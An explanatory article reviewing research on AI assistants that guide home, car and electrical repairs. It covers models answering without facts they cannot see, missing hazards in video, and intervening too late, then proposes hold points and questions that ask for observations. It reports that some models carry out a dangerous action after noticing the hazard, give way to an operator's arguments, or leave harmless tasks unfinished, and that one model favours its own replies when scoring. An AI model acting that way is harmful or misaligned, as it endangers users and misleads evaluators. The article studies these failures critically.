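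Three of the original models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, were still available. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash replaced the others. Averaged across all three amounts of background, these six models still made an error in 47.5% of replies. Individual models averaged between 36% and 59%, and the lowest error rate for any model with any amount of background was 28%.

The corresponding average in the first round was 62%. Bali and colleagues found that the instructions helped, but the difference between 62% and 47.5% cannot be attributed to the instructions alone, because half the models had also changed.

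All five types of error persisted despite a general instruction to be careful. Claude Haiku 4.5 still confirmed a packet of Vaseline that it couldn't see. GPT-4o-mini praised a patient who had washed their hands and was still drying them, and told them to put the supplies on the counter. GPT-4o still said it didn't know whether the counter was clean, although the patient had just cleaned it. This last error is excessive caution. On a repair, it would mean asking a user to switch off a breaker that they had already switched off and tested. A general instruction to be careful apparently doesn't help a model identify which facts are missing.

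### Questions from people with broken phones

The wound-care questions were mostly harmless, and none was about a repair. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 991 questions from Reddit: 335 about phones, 306 about computers and 350 about recovering lost data. For each subject, one technician with more than ten years' experience wrote reference solutions and a second checked them. Another language model scored the answers for correctness, completeness, practicality and safety.

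An answer counted as safe if it was unlikely to lead a non-expert to damage the device, take an electrical risk or do anything else harmful. The table gives the share of English answers that passed, with different kinds of fault combined.

| Model | Phones | Computers | Data recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 88% | 96% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 57% | 79% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 76% | 76% |
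| Qwen 3.6 | 22% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude 4.6 | 18% | 47% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 13% | 36% | 66% |

Every model did worst on phones, partly because their lithium batteries can catch fire if bent or punctured. On the 31 questions about battery faults, GPT-5.4 gave 24 safe answers, Claude 4.6 gave eight and Gemini 3.1 gave two. Claude's unsafe answers often lacked adequate warnings about batteries, liquid damage or power faults. GPT-5.4 sometimes described a hazardous battery procedure without making clear where an amateur should stop. In data recovery, it sometimes recommended repair software before the user had copied the failing drive, which can destroy the files the user hoped to save.

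These scores probably exaggerate how often the same models leave out warnings in ordinary use. Rahman and colleagues told the models to fit both the diagnosis and the fix into one concise paragraph, without bullet points or headings, which made warnings easy to drop. They also gave the models only one turn and told them to work with the information given, which discouraged them from asking about anything missing. A person chatting with the same model would usually get a longer answer and could ask what might go wrong.

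The safety scores are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model from the same company as the top scorer, judged safety from the question and answer alone, though it had the technician's solution for judging correctness. It may have failed answers for omitting a warning that a technician would consider unnecessary, or passed dangerous ones. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that human experts should check the scores. Until they do, the figures are better for roughly ranking these models under this prompt than for estimating how many users would get hurt.

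Rahman and colleagues removed posts that relied on a photograph and didn't have enough detail in the text. The benchmark is easier than real life in this respect, because the models were never tested on the questions missing the most information.

An answer's technical quality was a poor guide to its safety. The correlation between correctness and safety was 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. Llama 4 Maverick was generally the least correct of the six models but had a better safety score than Claude 4.6 in all three subjects. This may be partly because its answers were less complete and so contained fewer steps that could go wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 gave the most complete and the safest answers.

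Rahman and colleagues also translated the questions into Bangla and had the models answer in Bangla. GPT-5.4's share of safe answers about phones fell from 75% to 47%. Some of that fall could be scoring error, because the model that scored the answers may be less reliable in Bangla. Even so, a company that has tested its assistant only in English knows little about how safe it is for households that speak another language.

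### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model may answer too soon because it fails to detect that a fact is missing, or it may be able to detect the gap but answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these two causes using 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

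The ten models tested, all fairly old by now, came from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 families. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

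These figures probably overstate the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. Most of the models called many clear questions ambiguous too, and a model that called everything ambiguous would get a perfect score on the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie also told the models to answer, which gave them a reason not to ask. But neither point can fully explain a difference between well over half and one in twenty.

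Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful, although they didn't test this explanation. They also found that models asked questions even less often when they had relevant Wikipedia passages to read. The 14 steps in the wound-care study had a similar effect. In both cases, text about the subject made a model more likely to proceed, even though the text lacked the fact that only the user could supply.

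*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested more recent models with a more realistic gap. It took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical exchanges for evaluating AI, and removed roughly the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would acknowledge that something was missing, qualify its advice or ask a question, rather than give a confident, definite answer as though the message were complete. Four models replied, and the same four then scored all the replies.

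| Model | Confident answers, scored by GPT-5.5 | Confident answers, scored by the three other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranks second best when it scores its own replies and second worst when it doesn't. Part of this difference arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient scorer overall. After allowing for that, Afrasyab estimated that it still favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, though with only 50 conversations this could be chance. Similar favouritism may have affected the device repair scores, where GPT-5.4 mini scored GPT-5.4. A 10-point bias would explain over half of GPT-5.4's 18-point lead over DeepSeek on phones, but less than a fifth of its 57-point lead over Claude 4.6.

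Human reviewers were mostly stricter than the AI scorers. Two independent clinicians read a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. One found 52% of the replies appropriate and the other 70%, while the four AI scorers approved between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four scorers approved. If electricians are similarly strict, a company that uses one model to check another's wiring advice will overestimate how good that advice is.

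Cutting messages in half is a crude way to remove information. Of the 33 different messages behind the clinicians' sample, Afrasyab judged that 14 could still be answered properly and that seven were writing or administrative tasks, where caution was irrelevant. When such cases were left out of the full test, under a somewhat different counting rule, Claude Opus 4.8 still had the lowest rate, at 7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash the highest, at 32%. Most of the cuts also left a visibly broken word, a clue that is absent from a message such as "Ok it's off, next".

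Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the confident answers. The same models got 92% to 96% right on 100 medical exam questions. Afrasyab then deleted the description of the patient from each question and added an option stating that there wasn't enough information. The models still picked one of the other answers 10% to 20% of the time.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and their error rates could well be lower because greater knowledge reduces wrong advice. Developers also seem able to make models better at noticing missing information, since Claude Opus 4.8 noticed it much more reliably than Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. But general knowledge doesn't include which switch the user moved, so a newer model still has to ask or allow for either.

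### Wiring, cars and walls

There has been little direct testing of AI advice on the jobs most likely to kill someone. In February 2025, HomeServe asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity nine questions based on popular searches on its own advice site. It concluded that Perplexity's answers were well structured, ChatGPT's lacked nuance in troubleshooting, and Gemini's could be too wordy. These comments are mostly about style. HomeServe's review didn't include scores, model versions or a list of the questions, so readers can't tell from it whether following any of the answers would have been dangerous.

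For cars, a journalist's trial is more informative because it includes some of the advice. The Autopian's *Here’s Why You Shouldn’t Blindly Trust AI For Car Repair* describes a 2020 Chevrolet Tahoe that wouldn't start the day after its owner's husband replaced a sun visor. The couple consulted an AI, and he disconnected the battery to reset the car's electronics, which didn't help. The journalist then described the problem to Google's AI and to ChatGPT. Google's answer focused on fuses, loose connections and the computer that controls functions such as the door locks. It recommended tightening the battery terminals but not measuring the voltage. ChatGPT began with fuses, including those for the airbags, and rated a drained battery as unlikely.

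The journalist would have tested the battery first, since a visor light left on overnight can drain even a new one. Nobody has reported what was wrong with the car, so the AI answers may have been right. Testing the battery first was still better, because it takes a minute with a cheap meter and disturbs nothing.

The wording of the question probably influenced the answers. It mentioned the visor, and both assistants based their diagnoses on it. Similarly, the user in the hall asked how to replace the light, which assumes that the fitting is faulty. If the fault is a loose connection in the ceiling box, the user could follow correct instructions for replacing the light and still leave the connection loose.

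Some users report better experiences. In *Claude diagnosed my washing machine problem in minutes*, Sood (2026) describes being convinced by an error code that the machine was beyond repair. By Sood's account, Claude's questions led to the real problem and saved the cost of a replacement. An error code is a good starting point for remote diagnosis because it comes from the machine's own sensors, but a ceiling doesn't produce one.

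A photograph doesn't always prevent a model from guessing. Collins (2026), in *‘I don't understand how this happens’*, reports that Google's Gemini invented a broken wire in a picture of a faulty clothes dryer. According to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта опасность нейросетей для ремонта бытовой техники* (2026), a Russian account of the same incident, the dryer's owner uploaded a photograph of the heating element, and Gemini reported a break in the coil. The owner couldn't find it and asked for an arrow pointing to it. Gemini added an arrow to the picture and drew a break into the coil.

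Online commenters suspected that Gemini had used an image-generating tool, which redrew the part instead of marking the original photograph. This is one user's story, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It is worrying mainly because the owner did what a careful user should do, which was to doubt the diagnosis and ask to see the evidence. Comparing the new picture with the real coil would have exposed the mistake. The commenters recommended unplugging the dryer and testing the element with a meter, which would show whether the coil was broken without relying on a photograph.

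## How much does a live camera help?

The dryer's owner gave Gemini a single photograph. With a live camera, an assistant can watch the whole job and may see things the user would never think to photograph. To help in the hall, it would need three separate abilities: to notice that the stepladder is standing on a loose rug, to notice that the user has flipped the wall switch instead of the breaker, and to say so before the user touches a wire. Researchers have tested all three, and current models are much better at recognising trouble when asked about it than at speaking up unprompted.

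### Noticing a hazard in view

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests based partly on NEISS injury records. An AI model turned hospital narratives from 2023 into short written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. For the video tests, another model generated 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds, and 94 of them show a realistic risk of injury.

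When given the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four choices with an average accuracy of 92.3%. On the videos, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, while Gemini's fell much less. Google's researchers ran the tests and used Gemini to write the scenarios, which may have favoured it. All three models are also more than a year old. But part of the gap arises because a model watching a video, even a newer one, has to pick out the one fact that matters, such as a pill in a child's mouth, whereas whoever writes a scenario has already done that.

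A model that inspects a room also has to decide where to look. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets models walk around a simulated home, turn, look up and down, and report hazards such as an appliance in a sink or paper beside a lit stove. Each model's score combines the share of its reports that were correct with the share of hazards it found. The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 34.7%, while a person who did 50 of the 1,000 inspections scored 98%.

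Most of the models missed hazards more often than they invented them. GLM-5V-Turbo's reports were correct 59% of the time, but it found only 18% of the hazards. For electric shock, the best commercial model, GPT-5.5, found 29% of the hazards. A person could see all these hazards by walking around, and none were hidden behind plaster.

GPT-5.5 also spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and its score fell only 2.4 points when Yao and colleagues stopped it from walking. In a real repair the user moves the camera, so an assistant that never asks for another angle judges only what the user happens to film. Training can improve this: a small model trained on about 3,000 example inspections rose from 18.7% to 45.3%, ahead of every commercial model in the test.

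### Seeing the hazard and carrying on

Users' requests seldom mention the hazard. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six recent models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction is harmless and the danger is only in the scene. In one task, the model is told to light a candle that has a cotton curtain hanging a few centimetres above the wick. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when asked in chat what a robot should do, and took it in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm themselves. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no measurable increase.

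A repair assistant gives advice and doesn't move an arm, so the chat results are closer to its situation. Even there, replacing the written description of the scene with an image raised the rate of unsafe answers by 11 percentage points on average. In the candle task, unsafe answers rose from 26 of 60 to 57 of 60, probably because the model has to judge from an image how close the curtain is, which a description can state. The 57 may be too high, because Alt disagreed with the AI scorer on two candle answers in a sample he checked. Distances matter in repairs too, for instance between a raised ladder and a power line.

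Camera frames did help where the text was misleading. In one task, the "mug" the robot had to pick up was an image on a monitor, and a text log described it as being on the screen. Models working from the log tried to grasp it in 50 of 60 episodes, compared with 30 of 60 for models that had camera frames.

In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead, so failing to see the danger was not the main problem. Alt also had a scripted operator argue with models that refused, without offering any new facts. Models then gave way in 10% of chat episodes and 22% of robot episodes, usually after the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only two of 220 robot episodes but gave way to the operator's arguments in 54 more. The GPT models never gave way, though they left 20% and 28% of the harmless robot tasks unfinished.

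Householders often say "It's fine, I've turned it off," but this gives the assistant no new evidence about whether the wires are live. A camera is of little use if the assistant sees the householder flip the wrong switch and then accepts their word that the power is off.

### Noticing a mistake

To recognise a mistake, the assistant has to compare what the user is doing with what the job requires. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,458 videos, totalling 223.7 hours, of people cooking, handling objects, doing everyday tasks and exercising. At each tested moment, a model had to stay silent, give the next instruction, confirm a finished step, or point out an error and correct it.

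Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 out of 100 when the user needed an instruction, 20 when the user had made an error and 23 when the user needed a correction. Doubao-Seed-1.8 was also weaker on errors and corrections than on instructions. When someone in a video made a mistake while making a pizza in a mug, several models responded by reading out a later step of the recipe. The language models in the wound-care study did much the same without video.

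Some of the marking is fussy. An AI model wrote the reference remarks from human labels, and the one for the "mistake" in the pizza video is a reminder to use a clean, dry measuring spoon, which many good cooks would not bother to give. This lowers all the scores, perhaps the error scores most.

*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of proactive video assistants, uses clearer mistakes. Its videos show people shopping, finding their way, packing, tidying a desk and doing maintenance, following scripts with deliberate errors. Of 12 models, GPT-5.6-Luna scored highest at stepping in, at about 30 out of 100, and no other model reached 20. In one clip, the user has asked for directions to a room on the second floor, and the assistant correctly announces that floor. The user carries on down the stairs, and the assistant repeats its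 announcement.

### Deciding every second whether to speak

Someone who types a question has already decided when the assistant should reply. With live video, the system has to make that decision over and over. Cui and colleagues ran most of their models in a simple loop:

1. Once a second, the system takes a new frame from the video.
2. It gives the model that frame, the earlier frames it still holds, the user's original request and the text of the conversation.
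3. The model produces either a code word for silence, which the user never hears, or a remark.
4. The system adds the result to the text record and starts again.

A model that decides every second whether to speak makes 1,800 decisions during a half-hour repair. If the user makes one dangerous mistake and the model speaks needlessly at 1% of the other moments, the user hears about 18 needless interruptions along with the one that matters. When Liu and colleagues queried models every second, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro spoke needlessly at nearly half of all moments. Doubao-Seed-1.8 was mostly quiet, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the moments when it should have spoken.

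In *Omni-Life*, Hong, Shang and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in everyday scenes. The assistant has to speak at some point in 290 of their 400 videos and stay silent throughout the other 110.

| Who was watching | Required remarks made correctly and in time | Silent videos handled without a remark |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 92% |
| JoyAI | 20% | 0% |
| MOSS-VL | 6% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3% | 94% |
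| Gander | 1% | 99% |

The best model made no errors on 4.48% of the videos that required help, compared with 53.1% for people. The standard is strict because one missed or unnecessary remark counts as failing the whole video. No model fully succeeded on any of the 97 videos that needed more than one remark.

Gemini 3.8 Live made only one of the 68 remarks that should have headed off a problem. But when Hong and colleagues turned the same videos into multiple-choice questions, it chose the right thing to say 78% of the time, so it evidently recognised much that it never mentioned. Reminding models of their task raised the share of required remarks they made by up to 17 percentage points. It also added about 4.6 unwanted remarks for every minute they should have been silent, which few people would put up with during a repair.

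### Speaking in time

A correct warning can come too late to help. In a dashboard-camera clip used by Cui and colleagues, the gap to the vehicle in front closes quickly and the camera then jolts upwards. GPT-5.6-Luna gave its only warning 21.3 seconds after the moment the annotators had chosen, about 20 seconds after the jolt. This was an extreme case, as the model's median delay on the accident clips was 2.5 seconds, excluding clips where it gave no warning in time to count.

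The scoring penalizes lateness only lightly. Cui and colleagues multiply the credit for a correct response by e^(−0.05t), where t is the number of seconds by which the response is early or late. A correct warning that came 21.3 seconds late would keep about 34% of its credit, although a warning can't prevent a collision or shock that has already happened.

Some live systems are much quicker. *DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) found that the leading commercial models began to respond about half a second after a mistake became visible, while open models took one to ten seconds. However, only 51% to 65% of the commercial models' responses had the right content. The main scores for this task also don't penalize needless remarks, so a model that talked constantly would look prompt. When the danger emerged from what the user was saying, the same commercial models spoke at the right time in only about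 one case in five.

Faster responses alone would not have helped the models in *Omni-Life* much. Giving them ten extra seconds raised the share of required remarks they made by at most six percentage points, because they mostly said nothing useful.

Once a hand is moving towards a wire, even a half-second delay is too long, because the user still has to hear the warning and react. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the last useful moment to intervene in the ASIMOV-2.0 clips to within 0.75 seconds on average, but the question was about a robot that could physically step in. An assistant that can only speak has to intervene earlier, so it should establish that the wires are dead before the user picks up the screwdriver, and interrupt only as a backup.

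### What drops out of the picture

Processing video takes a lot of computing, so many systems keep only the latest footage. The models in *GuideMe* could see the last 60 seconds. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna kept 16 frames, or 16 seconds at one frame a second.

Suppose the user in the hall flicks the wall switch in the first minute, fetches a screwdriver, and reaches for the wires in the fourth. By then the assistant no longer has the frames that show the wrong switch, only the text of the conversation. If it mistakenly replied "Good, the power is off" at the time, that sentence is now its only record of what happened.

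A longer video window helps a little. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score rose from 40.3 with 30 seconds of video to 44.8 with 60 and 47.6 with 120, but going from 60 to 120 doubled the data to process. The text record of the assistant's earlier remarks matters more. Liu and colleagues normally gave each model a perfect transcript of what an ideal assistant would have said up to that point. When models had to use their own earlier remarks instead, Doubao-Seed-1.8 wrongly stayed silent at 51% of the tested moments, up from 6%, and Gemini 3 Pro at 36%, up from 23%. A real assistant has only its own remarks to use, so the headline scores overstate how well the models would do in practice.

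An assistant could write down what the camera shows while it is still in view, for example "user moved the wall switch, breaker not checked". Such a short note takes up almost no space, so the assistant could keep it for the whole job.

### Tests without a user

None of these results comes from someone following an assistant's advice during a real repair.

| Test | What the models saw | Could the model change what happened? |
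|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues | AI-generated clips | No |
| Yao and colleagues | A simulated home | Only where the camera went |
| Alt | Descriptions, images and a simulated robot arm | Yes, by moving the arm |
| Liu and colleagues | Recordings of real tasks | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Recordings, some of them scripted | No |
| Hong and colleagues | 277 generated videos and 123 real ones | No |
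| Chen and colleagues | Recorded and generated clips | No |

An assistant that asks good questions might do better than these scores suggest, because real users, unlike people in a recording, can answer a question, move the phone closer or stop when told to. But real users also film in bad light with a hand in front of the lens, which would make the assistant do worse.

The tests also don't show how a camera changes the user's behaviour. The students in the bicycle experiments described the job less often when the expert could see it. This did no harm when a human expert was watching, but a user who assumes the assistant has seen the rug under the ladder has no reason to mention it.

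Suppose a user without a camera mentions half of the hazards that matter. With a camera, the assistant notices 30% by itself, about the share that Seed-2.0-Pro found in the simulated home. If the share the user mentions drops to 40%, and the two overlook hazards independently, the assistant still learns of more hazards than it would without the camera, 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). But if the user mentions only 20%, it learns of fewer, 44% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). The true figures may be less favourable to the camera, since people and models probably overlook many of the same inconspicuous hazards.

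Video also seems likely to make people trust an assistant more, because people naturally take silence from someone who is watching as approval, but this is still an open question. With the models tested here, silence is weak evidence that the job is going well. An assistant can reduce the misunderstanding by telling the user at the start that it may miss things, and by still asking about the breaker even when the camera shows the panel.

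### What more sensing would cost

A camera is still worth having because it can show things that users don't know to report, such as a screwdriver used in place of an axle stand's locking pin or a misread breaker label. Models are improving, and the small model that Yao and colleagues trained suggests that some of the weakness comes from lack of training. A microphone could pick up a hiss or a fall, and a meter that sent its readings to the assistant would show voltage. But each extra sensor also gives the user another reason to assume that the assistant would have noticed any danger.

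The other drawback is the loss of privacy. At one frame a second, a half-hour repair produces 1,800 images of the inside of a home, when two or three photographs might have been enough. The frames may show children, medicines, post with a name and address, and the lock on the back door. The user may have agreed to be filmed, but the person helping at the breaker panel probably hasn't. A recording of electrical work that the law reserves for electricians could also give an insurer a reason to reject a claim.

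Processing the video on the phone would avoid sending it to a company, but phones need small, fast models. In the written ASIMOV-2.0 tests, GPT-5's two smaller versions were 17% and 19% less accurate at judging whether a risk was severe. For now, a household may have to accept a less accurate assistant to keep its video private.

A camera that is on only when needed avoids much of this. The assistant could ask for a few seconds of video after the user has moved the breaker, after the fitting is down, and before the user closes the ceiling box. Each time it would have something specific to check and could ask for a better angle. These models are poor at live monitoring but considerably better at answering a specific question about a picture. The user would have to understand that the assistant is not watching between clips.

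## What should the assistant find out before it gives the next step?

The assistant has to work out which facts are missing, because users often don't know which ones matter. A user who films the open ceiling box for five seconds at the assistant's request would probably have gone on to the next step if the assistant hadn't asked.

### Why people leave out the fact that matters

The best evidence on this comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios about an illness. For each scenario, people chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant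 conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. People without an assigned chatbot, most of whom searched the web or went to a health site they trusted, were better than the chatbot users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing a response.

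Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The users had the whole scenario in front of them, but it deliberately included irrelevant details, and they had to guess what to pass on. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Andrew Bean told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. A householder is worse off because they have no written description of hidden hazards, such as which wire in the ceiling is live.

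Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even without that detail, the second person's symptoms were alarming enough to justify asking how the headache began.

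Missing information explains only part of the poor results. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Someone using a repair assistant could miss a vital check in the same way if it appears among several optional tips.

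OpenAI told Riddle that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since fixed some of the problems. The conversations date from 2024, and newer models may well ask more questions. But people using a better model are no more likely to know what to mention.

### When a check is worth its cost

An assistant can't ask about everything, so it needs a way to decide which checks are worth doing. Suppose p is the chance that a hazard is present, L is the loss if the user goes ahead and meets it, C is the burden of a check on the same scale as L, and s is the chance that the check finds the hazard if it is there. Going ahead without the check has an expected loss of pL. Checking first has an expected loss of about C + p(1 − s)L, because the user bears the burden of the check every time and still meets the hazards it misses.

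For a voltage test at the ceiling, suppose the chance that the wire is still live is p = 0.05, the harm from touching a live wire is L = 1,000, the effort of testing is C = 1, and the test detects a live wire with probability s = 0.95. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 without the test and 1 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 3.5 with it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often a householder reaches for a wire that is still live, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The test is worth doing whenever p is above C/(sL), which here is about one in a thousand. By the same rule, the assistant should skip a question about something that could at worst scratch the paint. With L = 5, asking would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.25, which is less than the effort of 1.

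False alarms add to the expected loss from checking. Suppose the test wrongly indicates danger in 10% of safe jobs, and each false alarm means a loss of 20 units from delay or an unnecessary visit from an electrician. That adds 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.9, for a total of 5.4, still far below the 50 expected from going ahead without checking. If only one job in a thousand has the hazard, however, the expected loss is 1 from going ahead and about 3 from checking, nearly all of it from the test itself and false alarms. A less burdensome check, or one with fewer false alarms, might still be worthwhile.

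Unreliable answers lower s, the share of hazards that a question catches. If "Is the power off?" catches only 30% of the people who have moved the wrong switch, a "yes" reduces the chance of a live wire from 5% to about 3.6%, and the user still needs the voltage test. If the wires then test dead, that chance falls to about 0.2%. On these numbers, a second test would still be worth doing, but only if it could detect a live wire that the first one missed.

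*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that applies a more general version of this rule. Before each reply, it generates several guesses about what the user might want, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement is enough to justify asking. In a test on planning household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of a simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked.

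Asking first often gained nothing when the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards. That is a good reason not to ask which way the user wants a lampshade to face, but it doesn't apply to a step that risks an electric shock, because the harm can't be undone. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they were allowed to think, so giving a model more time is not a reliable way to make it ask.

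The method weighs only the possibilities that the model generates, so any hazard the model leaves out gets a probability of zero. For the few hazards that kill people, a fixed list of checks is safer than the model's own estimate of p.

### Four ways to reply

Once the assistant has noticed a gap, it has options besides answering or refusing. Bali and colleagues, who recorded the wound-care questions, propose four forms of reply and describe a drawback of each. The table applies them to repairs.

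| Form of reply | When it fits | User's question | Reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The assistant knows without seeing the job | "Do I need to try the tester again afterwards?" | "Yes, in case it failed while you were using it." | The user learns nothing about what the assistant can't see |
| Describe | The user can recognise the thing | "Is this the jacking point?" | "It should match the place marked in the car's handbook." | The user has to judge |
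| Ask | The user can supply the missing fact | "Is this the right breaker?" | "What went off when you moved it?" | An extra message in the middle of the job |
| Say what cannot be known | Neither of them can tell | "Is this neutral shared with another circuit?" | "I can't tell, and your tester can't show it. Leave those wires joined." | The user is left without an answer |

The last reply in the table includes a safe next step because someone on a ladder who is told only "I can't tell" may pull the wires apart to find out.

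In their replies to the 171 questions, the wound-care experts described an object 36 times, gave the patient a standard to judge by five times, and asked for clarification only four times. Descriptions suited that job because the patient could read the label on the Vaseline packet. A description of a wire is less reliable. If the assistant says the neutral wire is blue, a user whose ceiling has an unmarked switch cable may confidently pick out a live wire. Electrical work therefore needs more questions and tests than a dressing does. Bali and colleagues haven't tested whether a model that chooses among the four forms makes fewer errors.

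### Asking for what the user can see

The assistant should ask the user for observations instead of conclusions, as an ambulance call-taker does. To choose a question, it can suppose that the reassuring answer is false and work out what the user would then see, hear or read.

| Instead of asking | Ask | Answer that stops the job |
|---|---|---|
| Is the power off? | What is written beside the switch you moved? | "Nothing", or the name of another room |
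| Is the ladder steady? | What are its feet standing on? | A rug, or anything loose |
| Were the wires dead? | What did the tester do when you tried it again on the live source? | "Nothing" |
| Are the brakes all right? | When you hold the pedal down, does it stay firm or sink? | "It sinks" |
| Is the wall load-bearing? | Do the joists above run across it or alongside it? | "Across", or "I can't tell" |

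Before asking a question, the assistant should decide which answers would stop the job, or it may explain away a bad one. A reassuring answer doesn't always mean the job is safe. For example, a wall that runs parallel to the joists can still be load-bearing.

Vague words make it harder for a model to notice that it needs to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed facts from office and software tasks and gave the incomplete versions to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task step by step. In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash often made a confident wrong assumption when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail. The gap was sometimes easier to notice when the detail was simply missing. "It's off" can mislead a model in the same way, because it sounds like an answer to the question about the power but doesn't specify what is off.

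Each message should contain only one question. Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in the agents' questions was combining several in one. If the assistant asks which breaker the user moved, what else went off and whether anyone is at home, the user may reply "yes", and the assistant can't tell which question that answers.

### Where the work should stop

A hold point is a place in a procedure where work stops until a named check is passed. It belongs just before a step the user can't undo, such as touching a conductor, cutting a cable, going under a car or removing part of a wall. Steps that are easy to undo, such as unscrewing a lampshade, don't need one.

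A useful hold point specifies which result counts as a pass, what the user should do if they get any other result, and when a pass expires. For example, if the user tests the wires and then goes to answer the door, somebody may turn the power back on, so the user has to test again before touching them.

Questions about what the user wants should come much earlier. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested AI agents on long tasks and found that information about the goal helped only in roughly the first 10% of the work, while information about the materials to work with helped until about halfway. When the models chose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one never asked. For the hall light, the assistant should ask early whether the fitting needs replacing, but leave the voltage test until later because the result can go out of date.

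At a hold point, the assistant should give one step at a time. If a message contains both the test and the instruction to disconnect the wires, the user can skip the test, and the assistant can find out only if the user writes back. The user still needs an outline at the start to judge whether they have the tools and enough daylight. The outline can list disconnecting the wires as a step without explaining how to do it.

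When a user reports something that doesn't fit the plan, such as an extra cable or a tester that lights up after the breaker is off, the assistant has to recheck the assumption that the report contradicts and withdraw any instructions that depended on it. If the tester lights up, the breaker may be the wrong one, and any earlier conclusion about which circuits are off is also in doubt. These corrections are easier to make if the assistant's notes record whether each fact came from a measurement, a photograph or only the user's word.

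Current models don't reliably handle new information from the user. An AI judge found that agents misinterpreted the reply in 8% to 30% of the attempts where they asked a question, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues saw two conversations in which a model first answered correctly, then added wrong suggestions after the user supplied more detail. The assistant should therefore ask the user to pause work before it revises the plan, so that the user doesn't immediately act on a mistaken new one.

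### The ceiling light, with its hold points

Suppose the user in the hall lives somewhere that allows householders to do this job. The user writes that the light has stopped working and asks how to fit the new one. The assistant first asks whether a new bulb made any difference, because if one works, the light doesn't need replacing. The user has tried two without success. The assistant outlines the work, warns that the house will be without power for an hour or so, and asks what kind of voltage tester the user has. The user has a pen-type tester.

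That answer stops the job at its first hold point. A voltage pen can't prove that a wire is dead, so the assistant asks the user to leave the light in place until they have a two-pole tester and a proving unit. They need the proving unit to check the tester because no socket in the house will be live with the main switch off. The user comes back the next day with both.

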